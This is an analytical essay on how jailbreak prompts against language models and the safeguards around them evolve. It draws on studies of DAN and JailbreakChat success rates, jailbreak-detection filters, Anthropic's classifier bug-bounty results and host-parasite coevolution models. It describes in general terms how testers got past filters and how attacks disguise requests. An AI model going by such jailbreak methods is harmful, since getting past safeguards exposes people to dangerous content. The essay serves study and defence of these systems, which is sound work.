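Two Meta models also show the sign that gave away the November snapshot, a jailbreak doing worse than a bare question. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 each answered 39 per cent of Chu and colleagues' questions when asked directly. Inside the three JailbreakChat prompts, Llama 3 answered at most 2 per cent and Llama 3.1 none. The same prompts succeeded between 53 and 99 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5. Chu and colleagues suggest that the Llama models may detect features typical of jailbreaks as well as harmful requests. Both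 models came out about a year after these prompts became public, which gave Meta time to include them in safety training.

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, running 11 published jailbreak methods on four Llama models and eight of OpenAI's GPT models. One of the methods consists of handwritten prompts from public platforms. Success rates were lower on newer models than on older ones, most clearly within a single series, but small models sometimes resisted better than large ones. According to Huang and colleagues, this was because the small models could not follow the complicated instructions, so their answers were useless to the attacker.

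The newest models had one advantage in this test, because most of the prompts were written for an older model and then tried on others. When a method needed a model to develop its prompts on, Huang and colleagues used Llama 2 or GPT-4o-mini, both much older than the newest models available in 2026. The test fairly imitates what happens to a jailbreak that people share for months, but it is much weaker evidence about a new jailbreak written for a current model.

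### How far can the scores be trusted?

Huang and colleagues mainly examined how researchers decide whether a jailbreak has succeeded, and their results reflected badly on several earlier studies. They collected 660 answers from GPT-4o-mini, set aside those with a plain refusal such as "I'm sorry", and had people label 330 of the rest. An answer counted as a success only if it showed an understanding of the forbidden question and answered it completely. Their reported accuracy figures imply that 73 of the 330 met this standard.

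Chu and colleagues' scoring method, run on the same 330 answers, found 72 of the 73 successes in the human labels. It also counted 233 failures as successes, because it tends to accept any cooperative answer on the right subject. If the answers left out were all refusals, the success rate over the 660 attempts is 11 per cent by the human labels and 46 per cent by this method. Shen and colleagues' method missed all 73.

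Huang and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by leaving out plain refusals, which are easy to score and make up a large part of most experiments. Chu and colleagues had found that their own method agreed with human labels on 95 per cent of 640 answers. Huang and colleagues also ran both older methods with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They found that changing the judge could change a method's accuracy considerably, and that a stronger model did not always improve it.

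Because of the judge's errors, absolute figures such as 0.685 deserve little confidence, but those errors should largely cancel in a comparison between snapshots. They would not cancel if a new model gave long, friendly, empty answers where the old one had given real ones, because a lenient judge would miss the improvement. In the November test, the models refused simple sums, which suggests they were refusing flatly. Flat refusals are the easiest responses to score, so the drop from 0.671 to 0.103 is probably real even if neither number is exact.

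### Filters that learn every week

Developers can also patch the filters around a model, and Piet and colleagues measured how much weekly updates improve one. People label only the first month of prompts. After that, the detector labels each week's new prompts itself, and the team trains the next version on everything collected so far, treating those labels as correct. At one false alarm per thousand harmless prompts, this self-taught detector missed 0.3 per cent of jailbreaks over the whole period, against 4.2 per cent for a detector that was never updated after the first month. A third version, retrained each week on human labels, did no better than the self-taught one in this dataset.

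The result depends on the accuracy of the first version of the detector. When people labelled only the first week of prompts, the self-trained detector could not reach a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. At three in a thousand, it missed 2.7 per cent of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 4.4 per cent with monthly retraining. With retraining every two months it missed 4.5 per cent, the same as a detector that was never retrained. Small errors in the first version went into the training data, and longer gaps between retraining gave the prompts more time to diverge from those the detector had been trained on.

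Piet and colleagues also tried to save money by retraining on only half the data, choosing the prompts the detector was least certain about, which should include unfamiliar jailbreaks. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the retrained detector missed 2.2 per cent of jailbreaks, slightly more than the 2.0 per cent missed with no retraining. The detector is also most likely to mislabel the prompts it is uncertain about, and the errors accumulate without easy cases to balance them.

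### Active monitoring

Piet and colleagues' active monitoring tests a suspicious wrapper on other harmful questions. It runs only when the model's answer to the original prompt was harmful, which excludes most prompts. It uses ten questions, each about a different type of harm, and counts the wrapper as a jailbreak if the answers cover at least five types.

Using ten different types of harm helps the program distinguish universal jailbreaks from prompts that produce the same type of answer to every question. A long sexual role-play, for instance, may produce a sexual answer whatever question the program inserts, because the model just continues the story. All ten answers then show the same type of harm, and the program correctly concludes that the prompt is not a reusable wrapper. A universal jailbreak produces violent answers to violent questions, fraudulent answers to questions about fraud,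 and so on.

At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the method misses 4.1 per cent of jailbreaks that obtained a harmful answer. It misses 18.5 per cent when unsuccessful attempts are included, though developers have less reason to worry about those. The method is most useful against unfamiliar attacks. Piet and colleagues tested it on two automated attacks whose prompts look nothing like the handwritten ones in the training data. Among the attempts that produced harmful answers, active monitoring caught 79 per cent for one attack and 51 per cent for the other, while the self-taught detector caught 14 and 10 per cent.

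Active monitoring starts from a harmful answer, so it identifies a new jailbreak only after the jailbreak has worked at least once. Running ten extra questions for each suspicious prompt also takes too much computation for ordinary traffic. Piet and colleagues see it mainly as a way to alert human analysts, who could add the new type to the detector's training data. When active monitoring rechecked everything the detector passed, the combination caught 99.9 per cent of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 1.1 per cent.

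### Did the prompts change because of the filter?

Piet and colleagues built their detector after the 2023 prompts they ran it on were written, so no user ever encountered it. Without updates, it missed more jailbreaks over time. Users could not have been responding to the detector, so this rise measures how much jailbreak prompts changed over nine months for other reasons.

Piet and colleagues think the other reason was patching. In their account, developers trained their models against known jailbreaks, and different prompts replaced the ones that stopped working. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the results from the model snapshots fit it poorly. On GPT-3.5, the target of most shared jailbreaks, prompts from the large families worked nearly as well in June as in March, so users had little need to replace them during those months.

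Changes in popularity could explain some of this shift. The dataset dates each JailbreakChat wrapper by when its votes peaked, so a wrapper that became popular late in the year counts as new then, whether or not a patch contributed to its rise. A detector trained in the first month would get worse at recognising the mix of wrappers even if every wrapper still worked on every model.

The missing experiment would put such a detector in front of real users and compare the drift with and without it. Prompts would probably drift faster with the detector, because blocked users would have a reason to change their prompts, and those who found a way past would share it. Self-training might then do harm, because a detector that misses a new prompt labels it harmless and trains on that label, which makes the next version even more likely to miss it. Piet and colleagues avoided this because their prompts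 changed slowly, which is less likely when people are trying to get past the detector.

### Filters in live use

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of filters that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, meant for its own products. Language models generated the filters' training examples from a written set of rules, called a constitution, about what content to block and allow. One filter checked users' prompts and another checked the model's answers as it wrote them. Because the training starts from forbidden content, such filters need not be trained on a particular wrapper to block it, and Sharma and colleagues report that theirs resisted types of jailbreak absent from the training data.

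In a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude's website, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to produce answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, also at Anthropic, write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that these drawbacks limited the system's practical use.

Human testers also found ways past it. Cunningham and colleagues offered people rewards for finding universal jailbreaks and gave them eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The weaknesses the testers found arose partly because the older filter on answers checked them without the prompts that produced them. The team's replacement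 is a single filter that checks the answer together with the prompt.

| System | Testers' queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 100,000 queries | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |

The second row is weaker evidence than it looks. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four high-risk jailbreaks, and two or fewer would occur by chance about one time in five. The evidence for the two-stage version is stronger, with five found where the old rate predicts about 11. The times also suggest that the single filter is harder to break than the older system. The four jailbreaks that got answers to every question under the older system took testers an average of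 27 hours each, by their own reports, and the only one that did so against the single filter took 100.

The single filter used a larger model to read answers, so it cost about 50 per cent more to run than the pair it replaced. The team first cut this cost with a two-stage version, in which a small filter reads everything and passes on only what looks suspicious, about a tenth of the traffic, to a larger one. The small filter can be oversensitive because a false alarm at this stage leads to a second look, not a refusal. It costs about a third as much to run as the large one. If running the large filter on all traffic cost 1 unit, the first stage would cost 0.33 and the second 0.10, so the first stage accounts for about 77 per cent of the total. Together with newer models and some engineering improvements, the two-stage design made the system 5.4 times cheaper than the single filter.

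The final version replaces the small filter with a linear probe. Claude computes long lists of numbers at every word of its answer, and the probe uses fixed weights to add these up into a score for harmful content. Since Claude computes the numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. The second stage combines a probe with a separate filter model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the whole system uses less than a fortieth of the single filter's computation. If the figures from the two studies are comparable, that is under 1 per cent of the computation needed for the answers, down from 23.7 per cent.

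Wrongful refusals fell as well. The team ran the final version on live traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05 per cent of conversations, compared with 0.38 per cent for the older system. Some of the flagged conversations may be real attempts at misuse, so the rate of wrongful refusals may be lower than 0.05 per cent.

In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model gives, but one may still exist. The reward programme had found no such jailbreak for the two-stage version either, yet expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The final version is different, but those results show that whether testing finds a jailbreak depends heavily on who does it.

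Getting past the older filters also left the attacker with a less capable model. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on very difficult science questions, using two attacks that disguised requests and answers. The model answered 74.2 per cent correctly when asked normally, 49 per cent under one attack and 32.3 per cent under the other. The large difference between the two attacks worried the team, because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

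Anthropic published enough for outsiders to see what prompted its change. Testers found a weakness, and the company described it in general terms and built a filter to close it. For the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5, outsiders can only infer OpenAI's reasons from success rates.

However, the filters in these tests cover a much narrower subject, weapons capable of mass casualties, and the people attacking them were working for rewards. Most of the prompts on Reddit and FlowGPT were for other things, such as sexual stories, insults or political opinions, which these filters would let pass. For those requests, a shared jailbreak still only has to get past the model's own training and any other filters the developer runs.

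## How far does the comparison with hosts and parasites hold, and what does it predict?

When testers got past Anthropic's filters and the company rebuilt them, the two sides completed one round of something that resembles coevolution. Biologists have watched what happens over many such rounds. If jailbreaks follow similar rules, biology can help predict whether old prompts will ever work again, and whether newer prompts are stronger than older ones or merely different. The comparison pairs the terms like this:

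| Host and parasite | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| The parasite's genes | The wording of the prompt |
| Reproduction | Users copying and reposting the prompt |
| Mutation | Users editing it |
| The host | A model together with its filters |
| The cost of resistance | Over-refusal |

Biologists distinguish two main patterns of coevolution. Under fluctuating selection, a type becomes common, defences against it spread, and it declines while another type takes its place. In an arms race, both sides improve against everything they have met so far, so later parasites infect more types of host and later hosts resist more types of parasite. Buckingham and Ashby (2022), in *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites*, surveyed 219 theoretical studies and found that the pattern depends heavily on how specific infection is. When each type of parasite can infect only particular types of host, the types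 often rise and fall quickly. When some parasites can infect many types of host and others only a few, stable mixtures or slower cycles are more common, and some such models produce arms races.

For jailbreaks, specificity depends on what a safeguard detects. A safeguard that detects the wording of DAN prompts may stop only DAN prompts, while one that detects forbidden content, as Anthropic's filters do, may stop prompts from any family. These two cases lead to different equations.

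### A defence that stops one family at a time

Suppose jailbreaks come in two families, A and B, and each part of the developer's defence stops only one of them. Let q be family A's share of the prompts in use and p the share of the defence aimed at A. A prompt from family A gets through only when it meets the part aimed at B, so its success rate is 1 − p. For family B the rate is p. If users copy prompts in proportion to their successes, A's share in the next round is

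q′ = q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p].

The developer adjusts too, and moves effort towards whichever part of the defence has caught the most jailbreaks. The part aimed at A makes up p of the total and recognises a share q of the prompts it meets, so

p′ = pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)].

Start with an evenly divided defence (p = 0.5) and slightly more prompts from family A (q = 0.6). At first both families succeed half the time, so q stays at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. The defence has caught more prompts from A than from B, so p rises to 0.6. Repeating the calculation gives:

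| Round | Prompts from family A (q) | Defence aimed at A (p) | Success rate of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.692 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.308 | 0.692 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.500 | 0.038 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.962 | 0.038 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.998 | 0.500 | 0.50 |

The defence against A is strongest in rounds 2 and 3, when A is already declining. Family B grows to about 83 per cent of prompts, the defence shifts towards B, and by round 6 only 4 per cent of the defence still guards against A. Family A then returns to make up 96 per cent of prompts. The overall success rate rises and falls without either side making lasting progress.

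The swings also get bigger. If Q is the odds of A among prompts, q/(1 − q), and P is the odds in the defence, p/(1 − p), the equations become Q′ = Q/P and P′ = PQ, and the logarithm of each grows 16-fold every eight rounds. By round 12, A's share would be about five in a trillion, so in practice nobody would be using it and the cycle would stop. The swings grow because both sides make large changes all at once. If they changed in many small steps at the same speed, the product q(1 − q)p(1 − p) would stay constant and the cycle would repeat at the same size. Buckingham and Ashby report a similar sensitivity in the biological models, where cycles that persist in discrete time may die away in continuous time.

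The simulations in *Red Queen dynamics in multi-host and multi-parasite interaction system* kept cycling with up to 20 types of host and 20 types of parasite, as long as host types close to extinction could recover. Both sides can recover in the jailbreak contest, because developers can train a model against an old family again and people can repost archived prompts.

### A defence that also covers every older prompt

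If each new defence stops both the latest prompts and all earlier ones, old prompts never work again. With prompts and defences numbered by generation, a defence of generation d stops every prompt of generation d or earlier, so users need a prompt of generation d + 1. Once that prompt is common, the developer collects it and updates the defence to generation d + 1, and users then need a prompt of generation d + 2.

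Real safeguards are less absolute, so a gentler rule is more realistic. Let the success rate of a prompt of generation k against a defence of generation d be

success = 1 / (1 + 4^(d − k)).

A prompt works 50 per cent of the time against a defence of the same generation, 80 per cent of the time if it is one generation ahead, and 20 per cent of the time if it is one generation behind. If both sides advance by one generation each round, the success rate stays at 50 per cent even though each prompt is better than the last. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, in which each side must keep improving to hold its position.

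An arms race also affects how many kinds of prompt survive. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* describes a nested structure in bacteria and the viruses that infect them, in which each type can do everything its predecessors could and a little more. New types therefore replace old ones, and *The potential for arms race and Red Queen coevolution* notes that little variation remains, whereas the cycles of fluctuating selection preserve it. An arms race should therefore leave a few dominant families of prompts at any time, while fluctuating selection should let many old families survive at low numbers.

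Defences build up like a ratchet only if the developer keeps every old one, and each may have a drawback, such as more wrongful refusals. Suppose each generation of jailbreak prompts covered adds 0.1 percentage points to the wrongful refusal rate, and the developer will accept an increase of 0.5 points. The defence can then cover five generations. To cover a sixth, the developer has to drop an earlier one, whose prompts start working again, so the ratchet becomes a cycle.

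### Where prompts differ from parasites

Prompt wording is passed on much like genes: users copy texts with small changes and combine pieces of different prompts, as sexual reproduction combines genes. But a gene's information has to travel with the gene, whereas a user can take only the idea of a prompt and express it in different words. Edit distance would place the result in a new family. A safeguard that detects wording would also miss it, but one that detects the underlying trick might not. Families defined by wording may therefore seem to rise and fall while the same few tricks persist, so counts of such families will probably exaggerate fluctuating selection.

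Copying prompts is a weaker match for reproduction. A phage, a virus that infects bacteria, multiplies inside its host cell, so one that cannot infect leaves no descendants. Users can copy a jailbreak that no longer works because it is famous or funny, or because they haven't tried it. Suppose they copy blocked prompts at 80 per cent of the rate of working ones. In the equation for q′, the success rate 1 − p becomes 1 − 0.2p, and p becomes 1 − 0.2(1 − p). From the same starting point, the cycle takes about 22 rounds instead of eight, and family A's share of prompts stays above a third throughout the first cycle. At this rate of copying blocked prompts, fluctuating selection would be slow and hard to see in a year of data.

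Mutations, unlike edits to a prompt, arise without regard to what the parasite needs. *Using Microbial Microcosms to Study Host–parasite Coevolution* (Brockhurst, 2010) describes laboratory populations with millions of bacteria per millilitre, so large that copying errors soon supply useful variants. Jailbreak writers produce far fewer variants, but they read the refusal and change the part they think caused it, as the creator of DAN 2.5 did. They can also make several changes at once, whereas a mutant with all of them would be extremely rare. Prompts should therefore catch up with a new safeguard quickly, and users should sometimes invent a family that descends from nothing already in circulation. Neither equation allows for this. Under fluctuating selection, the invention would start a third family, and under the ratchet it could put the prompts several generations ahead in a day.

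Deliberate edits don't always improve a prompt, though. Writers often misjudge why a prompt worked, especially when a model's answers vary between attempts. If half of their edits make no difference and some make the prompt worse, other users still have to try the versions to find the good ones, which is ordinary selection.

### Where models differ from hosts

Resistant hosts become common because they survive and have more offspring. Models do not reproduce, and a jailbreak does not kill one. The harm usually falls on other people or on the company's reputation, so a developer has to notice the jailbreak, decide that it matters and make a patch. The equation for p′ assumes that defences automatically target the most common prompts. But a developer might ignore a popular prompt that only produces insults and act at once on a rare one that helps with weapons. Defences would then depend on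 how harmful a prompt is, and common but harmless prompts could keep working for years.

The immune system is a better parallel for model patching than natural selection among hosts, because it changes within a single body. *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space*, by Gandon, Buckling and colleagues, describes a patient with chronic hepatitis C whose blood was sampled over 14 years. Antibodies from 1990 could not neutralise the virus from either 1977 or 1990. Antibodies from a year later could neutralise the 1990 virus but still not the 1977 one. Defences can thus adapt to a parasite without hosts reproducing, and still fail against its older strains. A patched model resembles this patient if training on new jailbreaks displaces what it learned from old ones. If the developer keeps the old examples in the training data, a ratchet, in which new defences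 add to old ones, is the better description.

A single developer can also take just a day to replace the model that millions of people use. Host populations normally change gradually, because resistant and vulnerable individuals live side by side for generations. Variety among hosts also keeps the usual cycle going. *Population size impacts host–pathogen coevolution* found signs of fluctuating selection in host fertility when hosts and pathogens came from large populations, but not consistently when they came from small ones. A company that offers only one model is an extreme case of a small population.

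Because models are replaced suddenly, success rates should fall in steps on release dates and stay fairly level in between, so the large jumps in the table are more realistic than a smooth cycle. A family may also lose its last working target at once, though old snapshots delay this because some software keeps using them for months. The family may still work on models from other developers, and separate theory covers parasites that can use several hosts.

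Open-weight models are an exception because their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download and run. People who run these models can add filters, but no one can patch every downloaded copy. On an unpatched copy, only the prompts can adapt. A jailbreak that works on it will keep working, and the best available success rate can only rise as users find better prompts. Open-weight models could therefore preserve jailbreak families that patches have removed elsewhere, and users might later try those families on newer models.

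An unchanging model is also useful for measuring how jailbreak prompts change. Gandon and colleagues describe how researchers tracked the myxoma virus, which kills rabbits, by infecting the same laboratory line of rabbits with virus from different years. Any change in the death rate had to come from the virus. Researchers could test prompts from successive years on one old open-weight model in the same way.

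Over-refusal is a fair counterpart to the slower growth that can come with resistance in bacteria, since both are drawbacks of a broad defence. If resistance slows growth, vulnerable bacteria outgrow resistant ones whenever viruses are scarce, without anyone intervening. A model that refuses too much, however, stays that way until its developer responds to complaints, as OpenAI may have done with its December 2022 update.

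Developers can also reduce the over-refusal their safeguards cause, as Anthropic did when it rebuilt its filters. With a limit of 0.5 per cent, the hypothetical developer above could patch against five generations of prompts if each patch added 0.1 points of over-refusal, but 50 if each added 0.01. Developers will also accept more over-refusal on some subjects than on others. Perhaps the ratchet describes safeguards against weapons of mass destruction, while fluctuating selection describes safeguards against insults or sexual stories, where the harm is smaller and users notice wrongful refusals.

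### The time-shift test

The success rate of current prompts on the current model cannot distinguish the two patterns. Adaptations on the two sides may cancel out, so the rate can stay the same for years while both sides change a lot, as *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* explains for parasites. A time-shift test avoids this problem by testing one side against the other side's past, present and future versions. "Future" means later than the prompt, so a researcher in 2026 can test a prompt from March 2023 on a model from November 2023.

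Take three collections of prompts, from spring, summer and autumn, and a snapshot of the model from each season. The ratchet formula, with one generation per season, gives these success rates:

| Arms race (invented) | Spring model | Summer model | Autumn model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring prompts | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Summer prompts | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Autumn prompts | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

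Newer prompts do better within each column, and newer models resist better within each row. The diagonal, where prompts and model have the same date, is always 0.50, so anyone who tested only those combinations would conclude that nothing had changed.

For fluctuating selection, suppose most prompts belong to family A in spring, B in summer and C in autumn, after an earlier round in which B and then C had been common. Each model has a strong defence against the previous season's family and a weaker one against the family before that, because the developer lets old defences fade to make room for new ones. The results might be:

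| Fluctuating selection (invented) | Spring model | Summer model | Autumn model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring prompts (mostly A) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Summer prompts (mostly B) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Autumn prompts (mostly C) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Prompts now do best on the model of their own season. The spring prompts do very badly on the summer model but partly recover on the autumn one. The autumn prompts, though the newest, do badly on the oldest model because it still has a defence against family C. Neither result can happen in a pure arms race, so the most informative parts of the table are the corners where the prompt and model dates are furthest apart.

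The gap between dates matters as much as the number of them. Gandon and colleagues give a formula for a simple cycle with one gene on each side. Leaving out a term for pooled samples, and with parasites replaced by prompts, it is

success = ½ + a·cos(2π(L − D)/T),

where T is the length of the cycle, L is how far the prompts trail behind changes in the models, D is how much newer the prompts are than the model, and a sets the size of the swings. Suppose the cycle lasts 12 months, the prompts trail by a month and a half, and a is 0.2. Prompts as old as the model then succeed 64 per cent of the time, prompts a month newer 69 per cent and prompts a month older 55 per cent. This looks exactly like an arms race. With a gap of four months, the newer prompts succeed 55 per cent of the time and the older ones 31 per cent, so prompts of the model's own date do best and the cycle becomes visible. In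 general, prompts of the same date come out best only if the gap is more than 2L and less than T − 2L, here between three and nine months.

The formula also implies that the peak at the same date can appear only if L is less than a quarter of the cycle, which means the parasite follows its host closely. Users can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon, while the dated GPT-3.5 snapshots of 2023 came out months apart. So if jailbreaks do cycle, a well-spaced test should find that prompts work best on models from their own period.

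### What biologists found

Buckling and Rainey (2002), in *Antagonistic coevolution between a bacterium and a bacteriophage*, let the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* evolve together with a phage that infects it. Microbes are convenient for this because researchers can freeze samples at intervals and revive them later. Later phages infected a given population of bacteria more often than phages from the same time as the bacteria did, and earlier phages infected it less often. Buckling and Rainey tested over longer intervals than other studies of the same bacterium and phage, which makes their evidence for an arms race more convincing because short intervals can easily mislead.

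Brockhurst and his colleagues repeated the test in both directions. They stored samples every two days for several weeks, then tested bacteria from one date against phages from two samples earlier, the same date and two samples later. They also held the phages constant and varied the bacteria. In nearly all cases, later phages infected better and later bacteria resisted better. Testing both sides is important for jailbreaks too, because prompts could improve while models stayed the same, which would be adaptation without coevolution.

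Some races stop almost immediately. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* reviews early work, mostly on the gut bacterium *E. coli*, in which bacteria and phages completed between half a cycle and one and a half cycles. The bacteria then developed a resistance that the phages could not overcome, often by changing the surface molecules that the phages attach to. The equivalent for jailbreaks would be a safeguard that nobody could get past, and neither the cycle nor the ratchet would apply once it was in place.

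In *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011), Hall and colleagues found that the arms race between *Pseudomonas* and its phage slowed over time, while fluctuating selection continued and became more important. They attribute the slowdown to the growing fitness disadvantage of generalists, meaning phages that infect many types of bacteria and bacteria that resist many types of phage. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* adds that some of the populations contained phages that could infect every host and bacteria that could resist every phage. These generalists did not take over, which supports this explanation. An early arms race between jailbreaks and safeguards could likewise turn into a cycle, so several months of escalation would not show that it will continue.

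The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from a Belgian pond. In *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment*, Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues took two cores of mud containing dormant eggs of the water flea *Daphnia magna* and spores of *Pasteuria ramosa*, a bacterium that stops the fleas from reproducing. Each two-centimetre layer held two to four years of deposits, and the oldest was up to 39 years old. The team hatched the eggs and exposed the fleas to parasites from the same layer, the older layer below and the newer layer above. On average, parasites from the same layer infected 65 per cent of the fleas, compared with 55 per cent for those from the older layer and 57 per cent for those from the newer one.

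The peak in the middle is characteristic of fluctuating selection, but it is not large. Parasites from the same layer did better than past ones at 10 of 13 depths, and better than future ones at 11. The effect was clear in the experiment that used three parasite samples from each depth, but was not significant in the one that used a single sample. Decaestecker and colleagues suspect that differences between individual parasites hid it there. Testing jailbreaks with one prompt per date would have the same problem, since prompts from the same month can differ greatly in how well they work.

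Decaestecker and colleagues explain the peak partly by the thickness of the layers, since each may pool 10 to 20 generations of fleas. In their simulations, parasites from the near future did best, but when the team averaged over several generations, parasites from the same date did best. Gandon and colleagues point out that these simulations changed both the pooling and the gap between samples at once. In their formula, pooling only flattens the swings, and the gap determines where the peak appears. For jailbreaks, this means that combining a month's prompts into one collection should weaken the signal without creating a false pattern.

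The parasites in the pond also became more harmful over time. Their ability to infect fleas of their own time fluctuated without a trend, but parasites from later layers produced more spores and reduced the fleas' fertility more. Jailbreaks could change in a similar way, for example if the chance of getting an answer stayed level while the answers became more detailed.

The environment can also change the pattern of coevolution. Gómez, Ashby and Buckling (2015), in *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution*, let bacteria and viruses coevolve in soil and found that mixing the soil changed fluctuating selection into an arms race. Mixing brings hosts into contact with more parasites, which should favour broad resistance. Public forums similarly bring many jailbreak families to a developer's attention at once. Prompts that circulate only on private servers resemble the unmixed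 soil, so a move from Reddit to Discord might favour fluctuating selection. Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, found that more food reduced fluctuating selection. According to Brockhurst, resistance is less of a burden for bacteria in richer growth medium. Similarly, a developer with plenty of spare computing power can perhaps run broader safeguards. These parallels with jailbreaks are untested guesses.

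Natural conditions may favour cycles more than laboratories do. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* describes phages on horse chestnut leaves that were best at infecting bacteria from the recent past and worse at infecting those from four months earlier. Controlled tests of jailbreaks could also understate cycles if they leave out things that matter on public platforms, such as over-refusal complaints and careless copying.

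### The court jester

All these experiments keep outside conditions steady, but conditions in the market for language models change. In 1999 the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky gave the name Court Jester to the rival view that climate and other physical changes matter most. Like Solé, Benton (*The Red Queen and the Court Jester*) thinks that the Red Queen dominates over short periods and physical causes over long ones.

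For jailbreaks, the outside events are model releases that developers make for other reasons, such as better mathematics, lower running costs or a rival's announcement. A new model differs from its predecessor in many ways, any of which might accidentally break a jailbreak or make an old one work again. Huang and colleagues found that some small models resisted complicated jailbreaks only because they could not follow the instructions. A more capable successor could follow them, so an old prompt might succeed without anyone having edited it. A time-shift test would show this as a recovery, which researchers might mistake for fluctuating selection.

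Events other than changes to the safeguards also affected which prompts circulated. JailbreakChat closed, Reddit banned its largest jailbreak forum, and FlowGPT attracted people who wanted sexual role-play.

The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 refused harmless sums inside jailbreak prompts, which is hard to explain as an accident because general improvements would be unlikely to cause it. Still, OpenAI may have scheduled the release for commercial reasons and included its latest safety training because it was available. Outside events would then have set the timing, and the jailbreaks in circulation would have determined part of the content. This resembles Benton's compromise on a small scale, except that both influences would act in the same release instead of over different spans of time.

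Comparing popular and obscure prompts could help show whether developers respond to jailbreaks or releases break them by accident. If developers respond, a release should weaken widely shared prompts more than obscure ones of the same kind and initial strength. If the changes are accidental, popularity should make no difference, and some prompts should become more effective. The smaller families did keep slightly more of their success in November 2023, but their prompts also differed from the popular ones in other ways. For a cleaner comparison, researchers could write prompts they never publish and test them alongside equally strong public ones. Any extra loss of success among the public prompts would measure how much the developer was reacting to them. The loss among the unpublished prompts would reflect both accidental changes and safeguards general enough to stop prompts the developer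 had never seen.

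## Have jailbreak prompts escalated in response to patches?

If jailbreak prompts have escalated, newer ones should succeed more often than older ones on the same model. Liu, Deng and colleagues made that comparison for four numbered versions of DAN in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023). They took 78 jailbreak prompts from JailbreakChat in the spring of 2023 and wrote 40 forbidden questions, five for each of eight uses that OpenAI prohibited. They tried every question with every prompt five times, for 200 attempts per prompt on each model, and judged the answers by hand.

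| Version | Date given | Successes in 200 attempts | Successes in the 150 attempts on restricted subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN 5.0 | 25 February 2023 | 93 | 43 |
| DAN 7.0 | 25 February 2023 | 196 | 146 |
| DAN 8.6 | 25 February 2023 | 197 | 147 |
| DAN 9.0 | 6 March 2023 | 200 | 150 |

The last column leaves out political campaigning and high-risk government decisions. OpenAI's policy prohibited both, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered every question about them regardless of the surrounding prompt, so each version of DAN got 50 successes that it did not cause. On the other six subjects, DAN 5.0 succeeded 29 per cent of the time and the later versions at least 97 per cent.

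The scores rose in one big jump rather than steadily. DAN 7.0 failed four times and DAN 9.0 never failed, but this difference could be chance. If two equally good prompts fail four times between them, all four failures will fall on the first about 6 per cent of the time. The test was also too easy to separate the better prompts, since no prompt can score above 200 out of 200.

The dates don't help much either. Three versions share one date, which is probably the day JailbreakChat listed them. SessionGloomy had posted DAN 5.0 on Reddit three weeks earlier, on 4 February, and Tangermann mentioned a DAN 7.0 on 7 February. The big improvement may therefore have taken three days, or JailbreakChat's DAN 7.0 may have been a later text with the same number.

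The main difficulty is that Liu and colleagues tested all four versions at the same time, so their spring scores fit two different histories. DAN 5.0 may have succeeded 95 per cent of the time when it was new, before OpenAI patched it down to 29 per cent. Or it may have succeeded 29 per cent of the time from the start, and DAN 7.0 was simply a better prompt. Liu and colleagues favour the first history, attributing the older version's low score to OpenAI's efforts to ban it. In that case, later versions replaced earlier ones without necessarily being stronger. The journalists who found DAN 5.0 unreliable within days of its release give some support to the second history, though they made only a few attempts each.

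### Did prompts get longer when models changed?

Shen and colleagues found that the average jailbreak prompt grew longer over 2023. Length peaked in June, September and November, and they note that OpenAI released more capable, more secure versions of ChatGPT in those months. One would expect this pattern if users respond to stronger safeguards by adding instructions.

The June peak is hard to explain that way, because the June snapshot barely affected jailbreaks. The live chatbot may have been stricter than the snapshot, though. OpenAI also released GPT-4 in March, which was not a peak month. The data cover only a year of monthly averages, and OpenAI changed its product often, so some peaks will coincide with updates by chance.

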